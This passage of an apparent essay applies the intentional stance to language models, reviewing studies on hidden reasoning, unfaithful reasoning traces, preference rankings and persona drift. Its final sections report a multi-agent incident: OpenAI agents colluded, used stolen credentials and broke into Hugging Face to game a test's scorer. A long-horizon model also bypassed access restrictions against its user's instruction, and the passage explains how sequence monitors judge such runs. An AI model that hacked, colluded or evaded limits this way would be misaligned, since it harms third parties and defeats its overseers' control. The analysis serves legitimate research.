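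The model learned this only because its training also included readable solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Solutions in which each step depended on the last did not teach it to use the dots. This is because each dot gives the network room for extra computation that later passes can look up, but the dot itself records no result. Dots therefore help with work the network can do in parallel, whereas written results let each calculation build on the last for as long as the trace continues.

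Large recent models can use dots without such training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Dots or other filler raised Kimi's accuracy from 27% to 35%, but DeepSeek's only from 21% to 24%. The gains were larger on short chains of equations, where DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

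Brauer and colleagues then looked for the missing steps in the network's internal state at each dot. They translated each state into the words closest to it, removed what was common to all questions, and gave the top 50 candidates to a language model to interpret. This recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. For the tungsten question, those values would be 74, 6, and their sum, 80. When DeepSeek answered such questions wrongly, the two facts usually still appeared but the sum did not.

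The hidden values also had some effect on the answer. In another test, the team took pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied the hidden values for the dots from the first question to the second. The answer to the first question then typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases.

A reader of the dots sees no stated belief. The reader can still take the intentional stance, assume that the model knows both atomic numbers and wants the right total, and predict a correct answer, but that prediction would be wrong about two times in three. Someone who can see whether the sum has formed in the network's state would make much better predictions. In this case, the internal state is a better basis for attributing beliefs than the text.

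When DeepSeek wrote out its steps for the equations, each value appeared in its internal state just before it appeared in the text. In the layout with dots, the process looked more like the model's ordinary single-pass calculation spread over several positions. The experiments therefore don't show that readable traces are equally empty.

Latent reasoning models reason without writing out their steps. They feed the final list of numbers from one pass straight into the next, without choosing a token in between. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, each in two small versions that took six latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without the latent steps, so the researchers had reason to examine the contents of the steps only for the arithmetic problems.

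In one of these problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes over each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes over each of 8 sudokus. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten words closest to each latent step for the numbers in a correct solution. When the search could also take the starting numbers from the question, it found a complete solution for 93% of the problems that one model got right, and for between 65% and 71% of those that the other three got right. When every number had to come from the latent steps, the first model's figure fell to 65% and the others' to between 8% and 17%. Even with the question's numbers allowed, the search found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so it wasn't simply finding any solution it looked for.

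They also developed a method that doesn't need the correct solution beforehand. It proposes a calculation that would explain a latent step, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes to match. For example, if Carmen solved 6 crosswords instead of 3, the decoded 30 should become 60. In 67% of the most readable model's correct answers, every calculation passed all three of these checks.

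So a description such as "it works out the crossword time, then the sudoku time, and adds them" can fit a system that writes no words. But a mechanical description of the same three sums would fit equally well, and describing such simple arithmetic in terms of beliefs adds little. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that the models may be readable only because their training included worked solutions in ordinary notation.

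### A record that the next pass can use

Levy and colleagues, who introduced the comparison with a forgetful person at a whiteboard, offer an account that would explain all this. They argue that reasoning tokens are a state in the computing sense, meaning whatever a process needs to store to continue. A state only has to be useful for what comes next, so it need not describe what has happened, as a log does.

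Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. Each call of the program reads the numbers so far and adds the next:

1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42

To get the next number, the program multiplies the first existing number by the last, the second by the second-to-last, and so on, then adds the results. After 1, 1, 2, 5, this gives 1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1 = 14. The program needs the earlier numbers to get to 42, but those numbers don't describe the multiplications and additions that produced it. Believing that they do is what Levy and colleagues call the misconception of completeness. A version that worked out two numbers per call and wrote down only the second would leave an even shorter record.

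The other mistake is to assume that the symbols mean to the program what they mean to us. Imagine a version that adds 10 to everything it writes and subtracts 10 from everything it reads. Its record would be

11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52

and it would still report 42 at the end. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be a code for something else.

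It could be, but editing the record can reveal the code. Suppose someone changes the 15 to 16. If the program uses the numbers as written, its next entry should be 11×16 + 11×12 + 12×11 + 16×11 = 616. If it subtracts 10 first, the sum is 1×6 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 6×1 = 16, which it will write as 26. This edit distinguishes the two readings, and further edits could test others. Similarly, if replacing "the volume is fixed" with "the volume can change" in an English trace makes the model conclude what a chemist would conclude from the new sentence, then the ordinary reading predicts the model's behaviour, and it's hard to see what more an interpretationist could require. Levy and colleagues are right that the text alone doesn't establish what it means to the model. Edited traces can provide evidence about that, although English sentences have far more possible readings than numbers do.

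### Whether a trace has to explain the answer

Barez, Wu and colleagues make a well-known case against trusting traces in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to understand a model. They consider a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer causally depends on the trace, and the trace discloses all the relevant causes. They don't require each sentence of the trace to match one internal operation.

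Dennett's standard differs because it applies to patterns, not to explanations of how they arise. His second set of striped frames was close to bar code even though the process that made it had no rule for bars. Similarly, a description of the model's reasoning could be accurate enough to predict its answers while leaving out most of the computation. So a reasoning trace doesn't have to disclose the full computation for us to attribute beliefs at that level. The soundness of the reasoning matters only to the extent that a believer must be broadly rational, and people who make mistakes still have beliefs.

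Causal dependence is harder to dismiss. Dennett himself counts beliefs as causes because behaviour varies when beliefs vary, as with the "Free Lunch" sign. If a trace supports the claim that a model concluded B because the volume is fixed, changing that premise should usually have some effect. But Barez and colleagues' test is too strict, since they hold that an assertion is irrelevant if reversing it leaves the answer unchanged. A mathematician who knows two proofs of a theorem will still believe it after finding an error in either one, so by this rule neither proof would be a reason for her belief.

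Barez and colleagues' main evidence comes from hidden hints, which show that a trace can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Researchers slip a suggested answer into the question, and the model adopts it but justifies it on other grounds in its trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time, and R1 about 39%. Traces that leave out the hint are plainly deficient as accounts of what caused the answer.

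Macar and colleagues tested how these traces affect the model's answer once the hint is removed. They gave the 14-billion-weight R1 derivative exam questions along with a remark that a professor favoured one wrong option. They picked 40 questions on which the remark raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then placed the opening sentences of the trace after the question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model ended at the hinted answer. The rise was mostly gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present.

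The stated reasons therefore affected the model's conclusion, since they led a model that had never seen the hint to the same answer. An observer who read such a trace and attributed its conclusion to the model would predict the answer well. If the model started afresh on the same question without the hint, he would expect the same answer, because the stated reasons would all still be available, and he would often be wrong. Omitting the hint makes the trace a worse report of what caused the answer and a worse guide to what the model will say in new contexts, but it is not a reason against attributing the belief to the model within that trace.

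Silent corrections do count against reading the trace literally. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then adds 13 to the other two sides without comment. If those sides are 5 and 12, a literal reader predicts a perimeter of 33, but the model answers 30. The reader can treat the 16 as a slip, as we do with people, but must still count it as an exception. Barez and colleagues say that such errors are frequent in long mathematical problems. If the exceptions become common enough, it would be more efficient to ignore the trace and predict that the model will get the sum right.

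Macar and colleagues found a less visible influence when they had a model with eight billion weights decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They kept each CV the same and changed only the name, which suggested a man or a woman, and a black or a white candidate. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified made the model much more likely to say no, so anyone who read one in a trace could predict a rejection. The name affected which remarks the model tended to make, but the traces almost never mentioned this. To discover it, a reader would have to compare what the model wrote about the same CV under different names, because even careful editing of a single trace would not reveal it.

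## Experiments that compare one model across many contexts

Checking a belief or preference attributed to a model as a whole requires comparing many conversations, as does checking whether an applicant's name affects the hiring model. A good attribution should predict what the model does in contexts the observer hasn't seen, such as a reworded question, another language or a request at the end of a long chat.

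### One ranking from many forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea to preferences. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of possible events from a list of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The model had to answer A or B. The team usually put each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and then looked for one set of scores that would reproduce the choices. Each event has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the model picks event x over event y is

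P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a gap of 1 into 0.84. There are 124,750 possible pairs of events, so if the scores fit well, 1,000 numbers do the work of 124,750 separate predictions.

The scores can fit well only if the preferences are consistent. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak has no ranking of the three. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all groups of three would form a circle like this, because two of the eight possible results do. In the largest models, less than 1% did. The scores also predicted choices left out of the fitting better as the models grew.

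These tests mostly use new pairs in the same format. To test a different format, the team asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. How these rates compare with chance depends on the number of options per question. Guessing among five, for example, would succeed 20% of the time.

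The team also gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same choices in seven languages, with typing errors, with other phrasings and labels, and after long extracts from software projects. The scores correlated strongly each time. But a correlation can stay high even when many choices between similarly scored options flip, so these results support the broad ranking more strongly than any single answer.

Two other results limit what the ranking can predict. GPT-4o's scores implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. The scores therefore predict the model's forced choices but may not predict its answer to a direct question. The team also began some prompts with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." The scores of a simulated Bernie Sanders and a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez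 correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and a simulated Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. A single sentence can therefore change most of the ranking, which suggests that the ranking describes the character a model plays by default more than everything its weights can produce.

### Whether one ranking is enough

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that even the default choices come from one ranking. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They gave each model every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random labels.

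The researchers tested whether a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and task failed, and the preferences remained inconsistent when the team compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

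Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain these choices, because their test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. The formula in *Utility Engineering* gives each item its own spread, and with unequal spreads, a single ranking can fail the test. For example, if A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, the model picks A over B 92% of the time and B over C 58% of the time, but A over C only 65% of the time. The athlete case is stronger evidence against a single ranking, because the majority choices there form a cycle, which no values of μ and σ can produce.

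The researchers propose instead that a model has several rankings and draws one of them for each answer:

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × logistic(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the share of answers that use ranking k, αₖ is how often that ranking is replaced by a random choice, the θs are its scores, and the logistic function turns a difference in scores into a probability. They call this picture a parliament of thoughts. They say it describes the choices *as if* such rankings produced them, and they make no claim about the mechanism. Dennett would put it in roughly the same way.

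The number of rankings needed varied widely. One was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, where it spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals, but the same model needed about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five on the car dilemmas. Five was the maximum the researchers allowed, and their method became unreliable at that number, so we can conclude only that this model's choices were very mixed.

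Adding rankings always improves the fit to existing data, so the team hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, several rankings predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as one. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations, even though the method had found several rankings for most models on those tasks too. By the predictive standard, an observer has little reason to attribute the extra rankings for jokes and city populations. The comparison also left out the version with a separate spread for each item, which might have closed part of the gap.

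In several rankings from factual questions, a model seemed confused about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, together covering 41% of its answers, put Denver third, while its main ranking put it 41st of the 50 cities. Saying that the model believes Denver is huge would be right for some of its answers and badly wrong for most.

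The formula draws a new ranking for each answer, so we can't use it to learn whether the model keeps one ranking throughout a conversation. An experimenter could test this by asking for ten comparisons in one conversation. The ranking would belong to the conversation if the early answers predicted the later ones better than the overall shares do, and to a single run of the model if they didn't.

### Wording, labels and the order of the options

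When a choice is close, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" whichever event has that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as how the models express indifference when they have to choose. They average over both orders of the events, so always answering "A" counts as an even split, and the resulting scores predict other choices better.

Averaging also discards a pattern that an observer could use to predict the model's answers. Suppose a model is close to indifferent about 100 pairs and answers "A" 90 times. Encoding those answers takes 100 bits if the observer predicts an even split, but only about 47 if the observer predicts that the model picks "A" 90% of the time when it is indifferent. Adding a small sum of money to option B tests whether the model is in fact indifferent. An indifferent model should switch to B, while a system stuck on the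 first label should still pick A.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight models answered 18 value dilemmas in English translation, 40 times each. Compared with the original language, the average profile moved by about 0.20, and between two and six choices flipped. But the relations between models held, and Anthropic's Opus model was still below its Haiku model. A model's profile may therefore be a good guide to how it will differ from other models in a new language, even if it is a poor guide to what it will answer.

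Sensitivity to context also differs between models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offered 30 models a choice between a short-term and a long-term option in eight scenarios. The share of long-term choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely moved for others. An observer could treat steadiness across scenarios as another trait of a model and trust the profiles of steady models more.

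Some effects of a prompt's wording are regular enough to predict without attributing preferences to the model. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a wording that favoured the first option in choices between names was likely to do the same in choices between cities. Prompts phrased as commands seemed to favour the first option more strongly, and those with a remark in brackets may favour the second. An observer should allow for these effects before concluding that a model prefers one of the names.

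But not every rewording is neutral. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which proposes a way to compare models' stated and revealed preferences, includes an option described once as 100 people saved and once as 200 people dying. Framing of this kind changes people's choices too, so switching between the two versions doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person.

### How far a conversation moves the default assistant

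A model's character can change even if the question stays the same. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate, and averaged its internal activations for each role. They also recorded its activations when it answered as itself. The difference between these default activations and the average across roles is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its default character.

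Moving a model's activations along the direction changes its behaviour. When the team asked Qwen to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the default, it replied that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. In Qwen and Llama, keeping activations along the direction from falling below a typical value cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to elicit them, without lowering scores on ability tests.

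Another language model then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The models stayed near their default while helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The check in *Utility Engineering* placed preference questions after software extracts. Software is one of the subjects that move a model least, so the same check after a conversation about grief would be a harder test.

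The latest user message predicted the reading for the next reply well, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. It predicted the change from one reply to the next poorly, with an R² of only 0.10. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, the best unit for describing the character may be shorter than a conversation.

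The message depends on the conversation, a complication the researchers partly acknowledge. A message about panic attacks usually comes from a conversation full of distress, so some of its success may come from revealing what kind of conversation it is. Adding the same message to a coding chat and to a therapy-like chat would separate the message's influence from the conversation's.

Another of their experiments does suggest that earlier turns matter. Qwen and the two other models first played a role while answering a harmless question, and then received a harmful request. The reading from the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second turn, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default but the demon gave more harmful replies.

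Prompts that assign a harmful character have a much larger effect. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the researchers' harmful questions without such a prompt, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. "It declines harmful requests" therefore describes these models very well in ordinary conversations but poorly under such prompts. Lu and colleagues describe training as tethering a model only loosely to its assistant character.

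### Telling a new belief from a role

When a prompt introduces a character, that character may contradict the default assistant. The model may then have different beliefs, or it may be pretending. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why it is hard to tell which. An observer who knows two out of a creature's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and in conversation its only actions are statements.

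In one test scenario, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also wrote "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". When asked who had probably written prompts like this one, it often named an AI safety researcher. An observer who took its statement as a lie to the President would probably be misreading fiction.

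The Google DeepMind paper compared such prompts with a plainer one that told Gemini it was Qwen, a model from another company. After each kind of prompt, a user wrote "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself.

| Instruction | What Gemini did when released from the role |
|---|---|
| An elaborate invented scenario | Almost always said that it was Gemini |
| "Pretend you are Qwen" | Went back to being Gemini |
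| "You are Qwen", stated as a fact | Usually went on saying that it was Qwen |

With the plain statement, Gemini usually gave up the new identity only after extensive questioning and convincing evidence, or after prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The team concludes that this prompt changes what the model believes about itself. A pretence, by contrast, should end when someone calls it off, without the evidence needed to change a belief.

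The team considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, and rejected this because "Pretend you are Qwen" had a different effect. That isn't conclusive, because an obedient system could treat "pretend" as an instruction that a user may cancel, and "you are" as one that stands. A better test would be to ask about things the instruction doesn't mention, such as the model's guess about when its training ended, since a belief should affect those answers too.

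If this is a belief, it belongs to the conversation. In a fresh chat, Gemini says that it is Gemini, and the team couldn't easily persuade it otherwise without such an instruction. The team bases its broader claim, that models' beliefs depend far more on context than people's do, on cases like this and on argument, not on a measurement of both models and people.

### Noise within a context and differences between contexts

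When a model gives the same answer in 80% of contexts, its answers form a real pattern with noise, like the striped frames. But the same 80% can arise in different ways. Suppose three models each answer the argon question ten times in each of 100 contexts, and each answers B 800 times out of 1,000.

| Model | How the answers fall | Bits if one probability covers all contexts | Bits if each context has its own |
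|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | B in 80% of runs, in every context | 722 | 722 |
| Switching | Always B in 80 contexts, always C in 20 | 722 | 0, plus about 72 to list the contexts |
| Mixed | B in 95% of runs in 80 contexts, in 20% of runs in the other 20 | 722 | 373, plus about 72 to list the contexts |

Knowing the context doesn't help to predict the steady model's answers. Its belief in B belongs to the model as a whole, and the exceptions arise within single runs, so only the reasoning trace could help to predict them. The context fully determines the switching model's answers, so it is more accurate to say that this model believes B in some conversations and C in others. Someone who asks the question only once in each context would get about 80 Bs from each of the three models and couldn't tell them apart.

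If one short rule covers the 20 exceptions, for example that the user insists on C in each of them, that rule describes the whole model and, unlike a list of contexts, also applies to contexts that nobody has tried. A belief that changes with the prompt is therefore best attributed to the conversation when the changes follow no rule simple enough to state, or when they depend on information the user has supplied.

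### Predicting the same answers from three sources

An experiment could compare the levels of attribution directly. The experimenter chooses 300 questions: 100 about facts, 100 about preferences, and 100 requests that test a trait, such as whether the model will flatter a user. She puts each question in 50 contexts and runs the model 20 times in each, which makes 300,000 runs. She uses the answers from 25 contexts to make predictions and tests them on the other 25. The test contexts should include kinds that were missing from the first 25, such as long emotional conversations.

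Three observers then predict the same held-out answers:

- The first has only a profile of the model's beliefs, preferences and traits from the first 25 contexts, and makes the same prediction for a question in every new context.
- The second has the profile and the conversation up to the point where the model starts to reason.
- The third has all of this and the first half of the reasoning trace.

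The experimenter counts the bits each observer needs, and the differences show how much the conversation and the trace add. For the switching model, the conversation could reduce the total to zero if the observer could work out the rule, and the trace would then add nothing. For the steady model, the conversation would add nothing, so any improvement would have to come from the trace. For a fair comparison, each observer needs a counterpart who has the same evidence and computing budget but uses simple rules instead of beliefs.

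She should also ask the observers to predict the model's answer in a fresh conversation the next day. The trace may contain a sentence that gives away the answer it leads to, but for predicting the next day's answer it is only one more sample of how the model behaves. The profile could easily be the better predictor on this second test after being the worse one on the first.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Chawla and colleagues compare one ranking with several on held-out pairs, but both are kinds of profile, and no observer reads the conversation or the trace. They suggest analysing reasoning traces as an independent check on their rankings, but leave this to future work. Lu and colleagues predict a reading of the model's character from the latest message, and Boppana and colleagues predict answers from partial traces. None of these studies compares the profile, the conversation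 and the trace as predictors of the same answers.

The best level of attribution probably depends on what the observer attributes. For well-known facts it should be the profile, as Gemma 4 31B's single ranking of city populations suggests. A consistent ranking doesn't always show knowledge, though, and Chawla and colleagues think that some models have a single ranking of half-lives only because they know too little to be confused. For facts that a user supplies, the best level should be the conversation, and a model's answers about half-known facts, such as the size of Denver, may vary from one run to the next. Broad preferences in large models look stable enough to attribute to a profile, at least while the model keeps its default character. For traits such as declining harmful requests, the observer seems to need the conversation as well, since a prompt can reverse them.

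The result could still depend on the choice of test contexts. A set of mostly coding requests would favour the profile, because the default character hardly changes across them, while a set of mostly role prompts would favour the conversation. No mixture is neutral, so the experimenter has to draw the contexts from the situations in which she wants to predict the model's behaviour.

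## Which level investigators use for agents in real deployment

An investigator explaining an incident can't choose the contexts, as an experimenter can. She has only the record the incident left, and must decide how large a unit to describe. The most detailed public example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was running in July 2026. Each agent was one run of a language model on one task, in which the model reasoned, gave commands to a computer, read the results and continued, sometimes for days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the number of agents held responsible rose from one or two to about 700 after an outside investigation.

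### What the investigators read

METR, an AI research institute, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in 2026, after two of its staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

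The investigators received these messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the full reasoning traces. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the team had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search them for particular kinds of behaviour, one context at a time. The team also sorted the messages by type, followed individual agents by the names they gave themselves, and grouped the work into projects. It could not study single forward passes of the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn that model and METR had no way to run it.

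### A false belief that explains several days of work

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to make it look as if they had obtained the flag as intended. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and METR explains their behaviour by saying the paper led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

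An observer who attributed only true beliefs and a desire for a high score to the agents would have predicted that they would submit at once. Adding one false belief explains much of what they did instead, including why they called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen the flag, warned newcomers not to look at it, and wanted to know how the scorer worked. The false belief also has the kind of explanation that Dennett asks for. A commenter on the forum copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, points out that ExploitGym's published code does contain such a check, and that the agents wrongly assumed OpenAI used it.

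Hundreds of agents shared this belief, and many probably learned it from the message board, so it is simplest to attribute it once to all the agents there, rather than to a single trace or to the model in every context. METR does this when it writes that "the board" believed something.

### Whose motive it was

The investigators inferred motives agent by agent. They had GPT-5.6 Sol tag every reason it found in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

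| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

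GPT-5.6 Sol classified about 60 of these agents as motivated mainly by understanding the scorer, and about 30 as motivated mainly by finding solutions or other agents' records. From this and the surrounding messages, METR concludes that the attack as a whole "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked. Here the group's motive is a summary of its members' motives, just as "the jury thinks he is guilty" may mean only that most jurors think so.

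In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's first account is instead that the agents aimed to steal solutions to the test. The two accounts are rivals, like Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella, since both explain the break-in and most of the agents had both reasons. METR's best argument for its account is that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. But METR also says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the tags carefully.

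In some episodes, an observer can predict more by describing the group than by describing one agent. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the message board, passed its notes to PHASEONE[big], a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE[big] then took over the research and assigned work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. An observer who followed only the first agent would have lost track of its aim when its run ended, whereas one who followed the project could have expected the work to continue. This seems to resemble Birch's case of a doctor who inherits only a colleague's notes, except that here the notes were enough to keep the aim going.

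Agents also took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. One with a very large remaining budget worried that it would forfeit its chance, then decided that its prospects were already close to zero because it had seen the flag. Self-interest can explain this decision. Another agent wrote, in METR's paraphrase, that the experiment would help its peers after its own run had ended and that taking part would be altruistic. If we attributed to each agent only the desire to pass its own task, we would get this second case wrong.

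But the agent that invented these experiments, 49903, cancelled its own experiment shortly before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn. An observer who attributed a single will to the group would have expected it to go ahead. So neither level is enough alone, and the best account probably combines a shared aim with each agent's estimate of its own chances.

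Which agents joined the attack is easier to predict. METR counted 533 agents active on the message board in this period, and over 90% of them quickly joined. If exactly 90% had joined, an observer who knew the rate could record which ones did in about 250 bits, compared with 533 bits for one who guessed. The rule "an agent on the board will join" shortens the record this much without mentioning any belief or desire. Motives have to help predict something else, such as what the agents looked for once inside.

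Single sentences of doubt in a trace were a poor guide to whether an agent would stop. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. METR found that such doubts rarely changed what they did, although one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Ethical concerns still had some effect. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as a form of manipulation, and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed it had earlier found the stolen credentials that the others used.

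The attack faded partly for a reason no one could have predicted from the agents' motives. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of all eleven agents GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process stopped them. As with the alarm clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to find out what happened to the machine. PHASEONE[big] is a less clear case. It seemed to lose interest after other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the programs they were attacking, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

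### Judging a sequence of actions

Investigators look back over a finished run, whereas a monitor has to decide during the run whether to intervene. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company paused internal use of the model after it took actions that nobody had authorised. Earlier safety controls had mostly judged one action at a time, and OpenAI concluded that this no longer showed what the model was trying to do over a long run. It built a monitor that reads the run as it develops and can pause the work and alert the user. Answering the company's new question, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?", means identifying a goal.

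A sequence of steps may reveal more than a single step. Suppose that an agent is trying to get around a restriction in one run out of 1,000, and that a certain kind of harmless-looking step is twice as common in those runs as in the others. One such step raises the chance that the agent is trying to get around the restriction from 0.1% to 0.2%. Ten of them, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 51%. The steps of a real run depend on one another, so the evidence would usually build up more slowly.

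In one of OpenAI's examples, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. Each step could look acceptable, but together the steps would have led to something nobody would have approved. The model wrote in its reasoning trace, and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get round an automatic check, so a single sentence of the trace revealed the aim more quickly than the sequence of actions did. Monitors can't rely on this, because traces sometimes leave out what influenced the answer, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. OpenAI also said in September 2026 that reasoning traces had become less reliable to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

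Even a complete run can support two interpretations. In another example, a user told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the test's instructions said to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its access restrictions and posted them on GitHub. It may have disregarded the user's instruction or forgotten it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. This suggests that some apparent defiance is forgetting. Reminding the model of the instruction could help distinguish the two, since a reminder should stop a forgetful model but not a defiant one.

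To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no figures for catches or false alarms. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because of randomness and because the team couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly. To measure how much monitoring whole sequences contributed, one would have to run the same monitor twice on the same runs, once on separate actions and once on whole sequences, with the same limit on false alarms.

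### What an explanation after the event leaves open

The choices that METR and OpenAI made are evidence about which descriptions experts can use. METR's team had more than a thousand very long transcripts and organised them by the agents' aims and the group's projects. METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026) took a similar approach to single agents, rating incidents by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended and by what it did to avoid detection. But a description that is convenient for telling a story may not be the best predictor, and nobody in these cases counted errors for two competing descriptions.

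Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking the company. So nobody had made a prediction that the events could have refuted, and the investigators fitted the motives to an outcome they already knew. The table lists 367 reasons for the 100 agents, or nearly four each. With that many reasons available, an observer could explain almost anything the agents did next.

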